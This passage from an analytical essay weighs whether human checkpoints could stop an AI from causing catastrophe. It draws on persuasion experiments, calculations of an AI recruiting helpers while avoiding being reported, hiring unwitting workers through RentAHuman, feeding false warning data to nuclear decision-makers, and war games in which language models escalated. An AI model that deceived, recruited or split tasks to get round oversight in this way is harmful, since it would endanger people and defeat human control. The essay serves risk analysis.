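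When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline would matter a great deal to an AI that needed a dozen people to work together in secret for a year, because any of them might have second thoughts, but not to one that only needed an engineer to turn a key on one afternoon.

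These results come from current models, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about superintelligence. One study cited by Bengio and colleagues found that persuasiveness rose by about 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model. At that rate, a model trained with a thousand times as much computing power would gain between 5 and 6 points, which would make it more persuasive but far from irresistible. The trend may not hold for a system very different from existing models, and there is no direct evidence about how persuasive a superintelligence would be.

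### From a petition to a catastrophe

Giving a signature takes a minute and hurts nobody, and the researchers paid participants to stay for the conversation. But helping to cause a catastrophe could lead to prison or death, and almost everyone would think it monstrous. People outside a laboratory can also leave the conversation, ask a friend or hear the other side. No ethical experiment could measure how many people would agree to take part in mass murder, so estimating the danger from these results means extrapolating far beyond them.

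The effect would probably look tiny in percentage points, but it could still multiply the number of people willing to help. Suppose that people's willingness to do something follows a bell curve, and that everyone above a certain threshold does it. If half would sign a petition anyway, a conversation that raised everyone's willingness by half a standard deviation would bring the share to 69%, an effect about as large as in the second petition experiment. For an act that only 1 person in 10,000 would otherwise agree to, the same shift would raise the number to about 6 in 10,000. None of these experiments was large enough to detect such a change.

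There is no evidence that a conversation would shift people equally in both cases. Horror at the request might cancel the effect, and the finding that AI mostly mobilised existing supporters suggests that most people would not be swayed at all. But a low average tendency to comply offers little protection if an AI can find the few people who would agree.

### Asking fifty thousand people

Suppose 1 person in 10,000 would comply with a dangerous request, and an AI sends it to 50,000 people. The chance that at least one complies is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. But if 1 person in 1,000 reports the request, about 50 people will report it.

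| People asked | Chance of at least one helper | Expected number of reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | 50 | Almost zero |

An AI that asked more people for help would be more likely to find a helper but less able to keep the plan secret, because people who report would outnumber people who help by ten to one. If it sent all its requests at once, its chance of finding a helper without a single report would peak at 3.5%, when it asked about 950 people. If it asked one person at a time and stopped at the first who agreed, its chance of finding a helper before the first report would be 1 in 11, or about 9%.

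Reports protect people only if somebody acts on them. The 50 people might write to different police forces, employers and websites, and each report might look like a complaint about spam. If each report had an independent 2% chance of leading to an effective investigation, 50 of them would give a 64% chance. An agency that collected the reports and noticed that they matched could have a much better chance, if it moved faster than the helpers. Criminals who send phishing messages accept thousands of reports because each one does them little harm, but a report would be much more dangerous to an AI if investigators could trace the message and switch the AI off.

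The 99.3% figure also overstates what the AI would gain. It could expect about five helpers, but a random member of the public has no laboratory and no key to an industrial controller. Some of them might also be joking, incompetent or working for the police.

### Whether a warning protects people

Richards and colleagues proposed AI literacy as a defence against manipulation. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a brief version on 3,208 Americans. Before a conversation with an AI that would argue against their political views, some participants read a few sentences explaining that developers or users can prompt AI systems to persuade or manipulate, and that the systems' answers may be one-sided. The warning reduced the change in participants' views by about 48%. Also telling participants which side the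 AI would argue for had no detectable further effect. The warning did not significantly reduce their general trust in AI.

Bengio and colleagues had reported less encouraging findings a few months earlier. They found little evidence that AI literacy helps, and noted that labelling a text as AI-generated had not made it less persuasive. The difference may be that Orchinik and Rand's warning gave readers a reason to suspect the motives behind the text, whereas a label only identifies its source, although the studies also differed in other ways.

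Without a warning, people's views moved by only about 8 points out of 100, so the warning prevented a shift of a few points. Participants read it just before the conversation, and nobody knows how well they would remember it a month later. The experiments mostly measured opinions, which the petition experiments suggest are a poor guide to action. A warning about AI also cannot help someone who thinks the message comes from a colleague.

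If a warning halved compliance in the example of 50,000 requests, the chance of finding at least one helper would fall only from 99.3% to 92%. For an AI that had to stop at the first report, the same warning would cut the chance of success from 1 in 11 to 1 in 21. Warnings are therefore much more useful where reports have consequences. They might also make people more likely to report, but Orchinik and Rand did not test this.

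### A few powerful people

Mass messaging is unlikely to work when only a few people can take the step. Suppose that 50 engineers hold the right keys. If each had the same 1 in 10,000 chance of complying, an AI that asked them all would have about a 0.5% chance of getting at least one to comply. For an even chance, each engineer's probability of complying would have to be about 1.4%, or 140 times as high. The AI might try to raise it by studying each engineer for weeks and tailoring its approach. Bengio and colleagues report mixed evidence on tailoring, with some studies finding a gain of about 3 points and others finding almost none.

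An AI is much less likely to be reported if it approaches only a few people. At the same reporting rate of 1 in 1,000, there is only a 5% chance that any of the 50 engineers would raise the alarm, so the AI could fail to persuade most of them and probably still go unreported. Reporting, which provides much of the protection when an AI approaches the public, therefore provides very little when it approaches a short list. The exception would be if people with access to dangerous systems were much more willing to report than everyone else, which employers can encourage.

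An AI that persuaded a general, minister or company director might not need to persuade the hundreds of people who obey that person for ordinary reasons. Powerful people are harder to reach than the public, and they usually have advisers and rules that require somebody else's approval. Approval rules work best when people judge independently. If two officials must both approve an order, and each would independently make the mistake of approving it 1% of the time, both would do so once in 10,000 cases. If they both consulted the same AI and it misled them in the same way, the rate could be close to 1%. Time pressure increases the risk, most obviously for leaders in a nuclear crisis.

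### People who do not know what they are helping

All the rates so far are for people who understand the request. An AI could instead hide its purpose and ask for something that looks like ordinary work. Perhaps 1 person in 20 would then agree, and hardly anyone would report it. At that rate, asking 100 people would give a 99.4% chance of finding at least one helper. The people asked would also not feel the moral horror that makes petitions such a poor comparison.

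Experiments on bad advice come closer to this situation than experiments on politics. Bengio and colleagues describe one in which 108 people worked for half an hour on realistic tasks involving 40,000-word documents. An AI that was trying to cause mistakes raised their error rate by 40 percentage points, even though they had money at stake. The experiment did not compare the AI with a human saboteur.

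*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people learn to distrust an AI that misleads them. Participants answered difficult questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed some of them with an AI that argued for a particular answer. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people followed a consistently accurate AI 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong AI persuaded them 48% of the time. In another experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

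Participants had little at stake and knew little about the questions. True answers were easier to argue for than false ones only when people started out confident, which suggests that experts are harder to fool about their own work. An engineer who knows a plant well may notice that an update makes no sense. But people need feedback to learn that an adviser is unreliable, and someone who unknowingly takes one step towards a catastrophe may get none until it is too late. If the AI's advice had been sound for years, the engineer would have good reason to trust it again, and could turn the key believing it was routine maintenance.

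## Paying people who do not know the purpose

To persuade an engineer to turn a key, an AI has to make the engineer believe something, even if only that the job is routine. Payment can work without changing anyone's beliefs. A courier who accepts $20 to take a box across town needs no opinion about the sender or the contents, and most couriers never ask. Persuasion fades over months, and a warning can halve its effect, but neither matters here because nobody is trying to change the courier's mind. Unlike today's robots, hired people can already climb stairs and open unfamiliar doors.

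An AI needs money to hire people. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, an analysis of criminal law, Krook (2026) points out that an AI agent can hire people on freelance sites such as Fiverr or Upwork only after its user has given it a bank card or a login. Users could therefore prevent the hiring by withholding these, but those who want help with shopping or travel have an ordinary reason to provide them.

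### Dividing a project into innocent parts

Someone organising a surprise party might hire a baker, a florist and the owner of a hall. Each does a normal job, and only the organiser knows how the jobs fit together. Krook worries that an AI agent could divide a crime the same way, into tasks that are each legal and unremarkable. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian attorney, applies the idea to covert surveillance of a person, where no worker would realise what the observations were for. Human criminals can also divide up their work, but an agent could write hundreds of small tasks in the time a person takes to write one email.

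A plan of this kind depends on three things:

- every part must look innocent to the person doing it;
- the workers must do their parts properly;
- somebody, or the AI itself, must be able to check the results and put them together.

People have at least once helped to build a weapon of mass destruction without knowing it. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, helped to enrich uranium for the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, and most of them learned what they had been making only after it was dropped. But the United States Army provided the factories, the training and the guards, and scientists who understood the whole process checked the work. The workers also knew that they were doing secret war work for their own government, which gave them a reason not to ask questions. An AI hiring strangers through a website would have none of these advantages.

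Strangers are unreliable, but an AI with money can partly make up for this by hiring more than one for each part of a project. In a hypothetical project with ten parts, where each worker delivers something usable 80% of the time, hiring one person per part gets all ten parts done in about 11% of attempts. With two people per part the figure is 66%, and with three it is 92%, as long as the failures are independent and the AI can tell good work from bad. At $25 each, 30 workers would cost $750. But each extra worker might also become suspicious and report the job. If each had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one report would rise from about 10% with ten workers to 26% with 30.

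An AI may find it harder to tell good work from bad than to hire someone. If it receives a photograph and a message saying the job is finished, it has only what the worker chose to send. Zhu and Cai reviewed evidence published up to August 2026. They found much better evidence that AI systems had gained new ways to act than that they could complete tasks robustly, recover from errors or have their results independently verified.

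### A marketplace for AI agents

In early February 2026 the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and a co-founder, Patricia Tani, launched RentAHuman, a website that lets AI agents hire people, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). Workers list their skills, location and price, and an agent can search the profiles or post a task, which the site calls a bounty. Early offers included $100 to hold up a sign saying that an AI had paid for it, and $5 for photographs of things an AI might find "fascinating or confusing", according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. The article describes the site as probably a gimmick. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported that the site claimed more than 81,000 workers but only about 80 active agents.

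For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), Mehta and Deshkumar collected all 303 tasks that the site listed publicly on 20 February. They separately judged whether each task was relevant to security and settled their disagreements about 24 of them by discussion. They then sorted the abusive tasks into six classes.

| Class of abuse | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Gathering or checking information about places, organisations or people | 12 |
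| Creating accounts for somebody else's use | 8 |
| Faking interest on social media | 5 |
| Abusing referral bonuses | 5 |
| Impersonating somebody at work | 4 |
| Getting round a login check | 1 |

Some of these are plainly fraud, but the largest class is doubtful. Seven of its 12 tasks asked workers to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. Mehta and Deshkumar counted them because an automated system seems to have posted the tasks and collected the answers, and someone could use the same arrangement to scout a target. The calls may have been harmless, but the workers who made them had no way to find out, and a divided project relies on workers not knowing its purpose.

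The median pay was $25 per worker, after Mehta and Deshkumar excluded two joke offers of about a million dollars. Their abstract gives this as the pay for abusive tasks, but it is the median for all tasks. In four of the six classes of abusive tasks, the median was $13 or less.

Mehta and Deshkumar also tested seven simple screening rules, which looked for signs such as suspicious wording or many places at very low pay. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 tasks, and only one was a false alarm. This suggests that the site, which seemed to be doing no screening at the time, could have removed the crudest abuse with little effort. The rules would probably do worse on new tasks, because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after classifying the same 303. The counts also don't match, since the rules are reported to have caught 51 abusive tasks while the six classes contain only 35.

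Rules like these catch listings that look bad on their own. If every task in a project looks innocent, the site would have to search for connections between tasks, and nobody has tested how well that would work.

This kind of abuse is older than AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found it in about 30% of the jobs on one large freelance site. RentAHuman added a way for software to order the work.

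### Whether an AI was doing the hiring

Programs sent 99 of the 303 tasks (32.7%) directly to the site, through what Mehta and Deshkumar call programmatic channels. Of these, 52 used a key that the site issues to developers, and 47 used the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. The other 204 tasks came through the ordinary web page.

The channel shows how a task arrived, but not who decided to post it. A person can write a ten-line script that posts tasks without any AI, or can tell an AI assistant exactly what to post and approve the wording, so 32.7% is not a minimum for autonomous AI. Mehta and Deshkumar treat it as a minimum for automated posting, because software can also fill in a web page just as a person does.

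Mehta and Deshkumar looked for other signs of automation. The typical gap between posts was four minutes on the programmatic channels and 34 minutes on the web page. One account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds. Some listings told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, a mistake that a person reading the listing might well have caught. These signs are good evidence of automation, but a simple script could produce the same pattern. They found direct evidence of people using the site for abuse, but only suggestive evidence of AI agents going beyond what their users wanted.

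One of their examples shows that a request can easily look more autonomous than it was. An agent called Clawdia asked for somebody to bring a soft drink to a particular door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Mehta and Deshkumar present this as an order that went from software to the physical world with no apparent human review. Krook quotes more of the listing, in which the agent explains that "my human David" needs someone to meet him with a cold Pepsi. The drink, which nobody delivered, was for David, though he may never have read the listing.

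### How much work people did

Very few of the places for workers advertised on RentAHuman had been filled when Mehta and Deshkumar collected their data. The home page listed 12,049 "total bounties" that day. They found the same number by adding up the places in their 303 tasks, each of which can ask for up to 500 people, so the figure seems to count places. The study gives inconsistent figures for how many were filled. One table gives 0.8%, but the text says that 295 of the 303 tasks were at least partly filled, which cannot be right because 168 were still open. If 295 is the number of filled places, the rate is 2.4%. Nine tasks, mostly offers to pay for social media activity, accounted for 194 of the filled places.

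These figures may miss some work. One researcher applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page, did it, and sent proof. The poster got what the task asked for but never accepted the application or paid, so the site would not have counted the place as filled. Of the 37 tasks marked as completed, 35 showed no worker hired.

Reece Rogers, a reporter for *WIRED*, had a similar experience, which The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* summarises. Rogers offered to work for $5 an hour, but no agent got in touch. Rogers also got no reply about a $10 job promoting a podcast. One agent offered Rogers $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic's office on behalf of a start-up, and sent ten messages in 24 hours when Rogers hesitated. The last job was putting up flyers for 50 cents each. Rogers took a taxi to collect them, but the contact changed the meeting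 place during the trip and the flyers were not ready. After two days Rogers had earned nothing, and every job had been advertising for an AI start-up. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Rentahuman* likewise found that most of the tasks served to build excitement about AI.

Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells AI tools, relays even worse figures from an investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit*. In data from February, more than 400,000 of 500,000 worker profiles were duplicates, and every profile showed zero bookings. These figures need not contradict Mehta and Deshkumar, because the site handles direct bookings and posted tasks separately.

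RentAHuman was still running in late 2026. In October, iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026) described its tasks as usually brief. The site's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles, only slightly more than the 776,000 sign-ups JURIST reported in July, after more than half a million in the first two weeks. The page gives no count of completed jobs. Y Combinator, an investor in the company, lists a team of three in its profile *RentAHuman* and mentions live projects, including an AI-managed laundromat and recordings of people doing household chores. Robotics companies want such recordings to train robots that may one day replace hired workers.

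The site's poor record is weak evidence that AI could not hire people. It shows that few agents had both money and a reason to spend it on strangers in the site's first weeks. An agent with a bank card does not need RentAHuman, since it could book a courier or a cleaner from the same businesses that people use. How often agents already do this is unknown, because a courier company has no particular reason to record whether a person or a program filled in its form.

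### Who is responsible

If an errand turns out to be part of a crime, a court has to decide who committed the crime. Krook examines this mainly under British law, where most serious crimes require both an act and a guilty mind. Someone who performs the act in ignorance is an "innocent agent", and the law treats whoever used that person as the perpetrator. In an old English case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed part of it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child. His wife was not guilty, because she did not know about the poison.

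The principle is hard to apply when an AI takes Saunders's place. Software is not a legal person and cannot have a guilty mind in the legal sense. If the user wanted the crime, the user is guilty, and the case is fairly simple. But a user might ask only for a way to make money, and the AI might choose an illegal one and hire people to carry it out. In that case, the user did not intend the crime, the developer did not foresee it, and the workers did not know about it. Krook calls this a responsibility gap.

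Krook measures the gap by assessing the liability of a user, an AI agent, a developer and a hired worker in each of five scenarios, which gives 20 outcomes. The party is clearly liable in one outcome and not liable in nine. In the other ten, liability depends on what the party knew, intended or neglected. This tally makes the gap look wider than it is. Five of the nine outcomes without liability concern the AI agent, which cannot be liable in any scenario, and one party's innocence does not mean that a crime goes unpunished. The worrying cases are those in which the user gave a harmless instruction or cannot be identified. When nobody can identify the user, the worker may be the only person the police can find, and Krook expects that the police would then be under pressure to hold the worker responsible.

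Workers' liability depends on what they knew, although deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowledge. Krook thinks courts may come to expect workers to take reasonable care with suspicious requests from AI agents, and proposes strict liability, which requires no guilty mind, for users and workers where the risks are common knowledge. Such a rule would give workers a reason to ask questions, making them more likely to catch harmful tasks. But they would need to know when they were dealing with an AI, and RentAHuman labelled 300 of the 303 tasks in the study as posted by a human, including all those that arrived through a programmatic channel. A duty of care would also do little about requests that seem harmless, such as phoning a library, and might mostly deter honest people from taking legitimate work.

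JURIST notes that an AI agent cannot be a party to a contract, so a worker who is owed money may not know whom to sue. That makes paid workers less useful for a large hidden project, since people who doubt that they will be paid have little reason to be careful or to come back the next day.

The law is useful against catastrophe mainly as a deterrent, because convicting someone afterwards would not undo the harm. The threat of prison does not deter software, but it could make people more careful about giving an agent a bank card and a vague goal, and marketplaces more careful about what they list. RentAHuman can impose restrictions when it has a reason to. When JURIST's commentator registered from Iran, the site displayed a notice that its bounties were not available there.

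### Skilled and dangerous work

Most tasks on RentAHuman required no qualifications, and workers could do 91.7% of them from any location. Mehta and Deshkumar count only 14 tasks that required someone at a specific place, although their percentage implies about 25. Errands like these could help a stalker or a fraudster a good deal. They would be less useful for causing a global catastrophe, because the difficult steps are not errands.

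Industrial or scientific work that could kill large numbers of people usually requires trained staff and special premises, and often a revocable licence. It also requires materials whose suppliers may want to know who the customer is. People rarely do such work alone. A chemical plant will not admit a stranger who arrives with instructions from a website, and an employee who starts doing unexplained work has colleagues who can see it, ask about it and tell a manager.

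Skilled workers are also harder to keep ignorant, because the more a job depends on judgement, the more the worker has to know about its purpose. A courier can deliver a sealed box without knowing what is in it, but an engineer designing a pump has to know what will flow through it, at what pressure and for how long. An AI could give the engineer a false purpose, but it would then have to deceive an expert about the expert's own subject, which is much harder than telling a courier nothing. It could also split the job into pieces so small that no specialist sees enough to be suspicious, but that would leave the AI with more to put together, and the results of physical work are harder to combine than paragraphs in a document. The people running the machines at Oak Ridge could work without knowing the purpose because the people who had designed the machines knew it.

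These obstacles would hinder an AI much less if a company that already had the licences, buildings and trained staff let it do the purchasing and plan shifts than if it started from outside with money but no organisation. Workers would get their instructions through the usual system from an employer they had reason to trust, and suppliers would get any odd order for materials from a customer they had known for years. Workers might still notice something wrong, but they would probably report it to a manager, who might well ask the AI for an explanation.

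## Nuclear weapons

Strangers hired through a website could not get near a nuclear missile. The few people with access to these weapons work for nine governments, which select, train and watch them. Human checkpoints therefore look stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other means of destruction an AI might use. But one mistaken decision about their use, made in minutes, could kill hundreds of millions of people.

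### From a warning to a launch

Procedures differ between countries, and governments keep the details secret, but the American one is public in outline:

1. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine, and radars later track the missile.
2. Officers at a warning centre judge whether the signals mean an attack.
3. Commanders and advisers describe the situation and the options to the president.
4. The president decides, and uses a code to prove who is giving the order.
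5. A command centre sends the order to the crews, who check that it is genuine and launch the weapons.

The early-warning systems are partly automated, but they still rely on human operators to interpret the sensor data (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). People handle every step between the sensors and the launch crews by making judgments and talking to each other. The crews then do the physical work of launching, which at a land-based missile site requires at least two officers to act together. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a president who wanted to respond before it landed might have less than ten minutes to decide.

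Launch crews protect against forged orders by checking whether an order is genuine, but they cannot judge whether it is wise. If somebody deceives the president into ordering a launch, the order is still genuine, and the crews have trained for years to obey it. Protection against a mistaken launch therefore comes mostly from the president and the people who interpret attack warnings.

### RAND's three routes

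According to The Sociable, RAND's researchers considered three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons: a government might deliberately put AI into the decision chain, AI might deceive the people who decide, or it might take control of the weapons without authorisation. The AI would need a different kind of access in each case.

| Route | Does the AI need a connection to launch equipment? | Who would it have to mislead? |
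|---|---|---|
| A government lets AI decide on a launch | Yes, and the government provides it | Nobody |
| A government lets AI advise its leaders | No | Nobody on purpose, though bad advice could mislead the leader |
| AI spreads false political messages | No | The leader or the leader's advisers |
| AI falsifies technical data | No, but it needs access to the warning data | Warning officers, and then the leader |
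| AI takes control without authorisation | Yes | Nobody if the launch is fully automated, otherwise the crews |

Most people who imagine AI starting a nuclear war picture it taking control of weapons without authorisation, and the physical argument is strongest against this scenario. RAND treated it as a danger for a future in which nuclear safeguards had become weak, and expected that an AI would then work through computer networks rather than handle equipment itself. Such an AI could launch a weapon only if computers could fire it without a crew, so breaking into a network is not enough as long as a launch requires people to check the order and carry it out by hand.

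Governments could remove that obstacle themselves. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former American officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire discuss Perimeter, a Soviet system also known as Dead Hand, which was meant to ensure that the Soviet Union could retaliate even if an attack had killed its leaders. Most accounts say that a small crew in a bunker would still have made the final decision, but the system shows why a government might want more automation if it fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war.

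*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that a nuclear threat backed by an automated system can be more credible because people have less control over it. An enemy could not hope that a machine would hesitate, as a human leader might. A government could therefore remove a human check on launch for reasons that seem sensible to it, without any AI persuading it.

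### AI as an adviser

Public evidence from 2026 suggests that governments are bringing AI into the work surrounding the launch decision, but not into the decision itself. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military technology, said in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026) that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. The Pentagon was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although it had made some progress with AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems.

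AI could influence a decision to launch nuclear weapons even if a person always gives the order, because intelligence analysis informs that decision. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams argues that AI can affect how leaders detect threats, interpret warnings and judge an enemy's intentions. She doubts that human control means much if leaders depend on assessments made by AI, or if AI has sped up events so much that people cannot keep up without it.

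During the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026, the American military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, which greatly shortened the work. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi cites the strike as a warning against acting on assessments without properly checking the underlying intelligence. This does not establish that AI picked the school, and people have bombed the wrong buildings in many wars without AI. But a shorter process leaves less time to find mistakes, and a nuclear decision would leave far less time than an air campaign.

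### Language models in simulated crises

If leaders take advice from language models, how the models behave in a crisis matters. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run eight fictional countries and found that several of the models tended to escalate conflicts. Payne also describes a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, who gave language models and national security experts a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the scenario's wording strongly affected their responses.

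Payne's own study, published in February 2026, used longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players chose simultaneously from 30 options, which ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw descriptions of the options but no numbers ranking them by severity. Each player also announced an intention, which could be a lie. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew about the change.

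In 95% of the games, both sides made nuclear signals such as putting forces on alert. Actual use of the weapons was less common but still frequent. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached three higher levels of escalation. Tactical weapons are meant for use against military forces in a limited area, and strategic strikes would hit the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
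|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages in the last column come from very few cases. Each model played a leader 14 times, in 12 games against the other models and on both sides of one game against itself, so 7% is a single case. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately in its one case. In GPT-5.2's two cases, the accident rule turned a lesser choice into all-out war, though the lesser choices were a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign. Together, the three models played a leader 42 times and deliberately chose all-out war once.

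Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly. The mildest option the models chose was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it showed restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would stick to conventional forces. GPT-5.2 then launched a nuclear campaign. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the change. Still, a government that tested an AI adviser in exercises without deadlines could badly misjudge what the adviser would recommend with ten minutes left.

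In Payne's game, the model's choice took effect at once, whereas a real order has to pass through officers and crews. Nobody dies in a simulation, and a model may treat it as a contest to win, especially when one side's profile describes a leader who tolerates risk. No people played the game, so the study can't show that human players would have been more careful. Developers have also replaced all three models since then. The results are therefore weak evidence that AI would start a nuclear war and better evidence that its advice in a crisis could be dangerous. The danger depends on whether leaders would follow the advice, and the experiments on persuasion showed that people often follow a confident AI that is wrong.

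### Deceiving the people who decide

RAND distinguished two kinds of deception. "Soft" disinformation consists of messages about an adversary or its political system that lead decision-makers to believe a nuclear strike is necessary. "Hard" disinformation consists of manipulated technical data or signals. Neither requires the AI to handle a weapon, because the deceived leader would order the strike and the existing chain of command would carry it out.

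Political messages alone seem unlikely to provoke a nuclear attack. During the Cold War, American and Soviet leaders received decades of hostile propaganda and alarming intelligence about each other, and neither side used a nuclear weapon against the other. False technical data could be more dangerous because leaders would have only minutes to decide how to respond.

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were very tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radars had detected no missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. He was right, though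 he later admitted he had not been certain. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the heat of rocket engines.

Petrov's case is an example of a human checkpoint working as sceptics hope. The warning system reported an attack with high confidence, and Petrov, who understood both the system and the enemy, refused to believe it. He could not have launched anything himself, and the officers above him might also have doubted the alarm, so nobody can say that he alone prevented a war.

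The checkpoint is much less certain to hold if the false evidence is consistent. Two of Petrov's reasons for doubting the warning were that it showed too few missiles and that the radars had not detected what the satellites had. If both systems had shown hundreds of missiles, his remaining reason would have been a general distrust of new equipment. Producing such evidence would be far harder than fooling one satellite, because governments guard their warning systems and deliberately use different kinds of sensor. An AI that combined all the sensor data into one assessment would weaken this protection, because its readers might no longer see that two sensors had given conflicting readings.

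How much an officer should trust an alarm also depends on how likely an attack already seemed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a false alarm good enough to fool every sensor occurs on one day in 10,000, and that a real attack always sets off the alarm. On a quiet day, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, an alarm has about a 1% chance of being real. In a crisis, when the chance of an attack that day is one in 1,000, the same alarm has a 91% chance of being real. Political deception could therefore make false data much more convincing, even if the deception alone would never persuade a leader to attack.

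An AI that faked a nuclear attack could not make warheads arrive, so a government that waited half an hour would learn the truth. A government can wait if it is confident that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike, and that confidence rests mainly on submarines being hard to find. Vaddi and McGuire discuss whether future AI could make them easy to find. If it did, a country might feel it had to launch before its submarines were lost, and AI would have made war more likely without deceiving anybody or entering any command system. This danger falls outside RAND's three routes.

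Waiting also doesn't help when the warning is a prediction. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the American military is increasingly building AI into systems that predict when an enemy is about to launch and identify what the military could disable beforehand to prevent a first strike. Military planners call this "left of launch". Radar can be used to check a satellite's report of a missile in flight, but not a forecast that one will fly tomorrow. If the forecast led to an attack on the enemy's missiles, people might never find out whether it had been correct.

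AI could also make false alarms rarer. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the United States Space Force that used an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it was a missile. Agahi adds that AI could compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or recognise that a sensor was faulty. Software of this kind might well have recognised the sunlight in 1983. It would be most useful as an extra check that officers could overrule. Replacing the officers would remove their knowledge of politics, which Petrov drew on for his best argument, since it concerned how a country would start a nuclear war rather than the signal on the screen.

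### Whether a nuclear war could be existential

RAND's finding on extinction is about the weapons' effects, regardless of who launches them. Vermeer gave the reasoning in Scientific American. If an AI somehow launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the explosions could not reach everyone because people are too dispersed. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, even if the AI targeted the places with the most material to burn. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

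If each of 12,000 warheads destroyed everything in an area of 100 square kilometres, roughly the size of Paris, together they would destroy 1.2 million square kilometres, or about 0.8% of the Earth's land. The share of humanity killed would be many times larger because people crowd into cities, but the population is dispersed enough that billions of people live outside the destroyed area.

The comparison with the dinosaurs is weaker, because a nuclear war might end farming even if it produced less ash than the impact that killed them. Showing that people would survive requires an estimate of how much food they could still grow.

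Lili Xia and colleagues published the most widely cited study of famine after nuclear war in *Nature Food* in 2022. They modelled wars that put between 5 million and 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and calculated how far crops, fisheries and livestock would decline as the soot blocked sunlight. They estimated that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan. In the worst case, a war between the United States and Russia, the calories from crops would fall by about 90% within a few years. The figure of more than five billion deaths mentioned earlier comes from this scenario. Australia and New Zealand would do comparatively well.

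The estimate assumes that countries stop trading food, and it counts the people whom each country could no longer feed by the end of the second year. Deaths could be lower if farmers switched to hardier crops or governments shared food. But the estimate also leaves out some damage, such as the effect of stronger ultraviolet light on crops. The largest dispute is about the soot. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot would stay too low in the atmosphere to block sunlight for years. Scientists on the other side replied that Reisner's team had modelled fires with too little to burn, and nobody can settle the dispute by experiment.

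Even under the most pessimistic of these soot estimates, some people would probably survive, so RAND's conclusion holds up well. Whether such a war would be an existential catastrophe depends on whether the survivors could rebuild. There is no historical evidence on that, because no collapse has ever been global.

An AI that still depended on people would have a strong reason to avoid nuclear war, but that would not prevent one caused by a faulty warning system, a reckless adviser or a person using AI to provoke it. These dangers are more plausible than an AI deliberately starting a nuclear war itself.

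### Promises to keep humans in control

Governments have begun to promise that people, rather than AI, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States made this commitment for itself, and China publicly agreed with it in November 2024. Scharre and Depp call the agreement a valuable first step that leaves much work to do.

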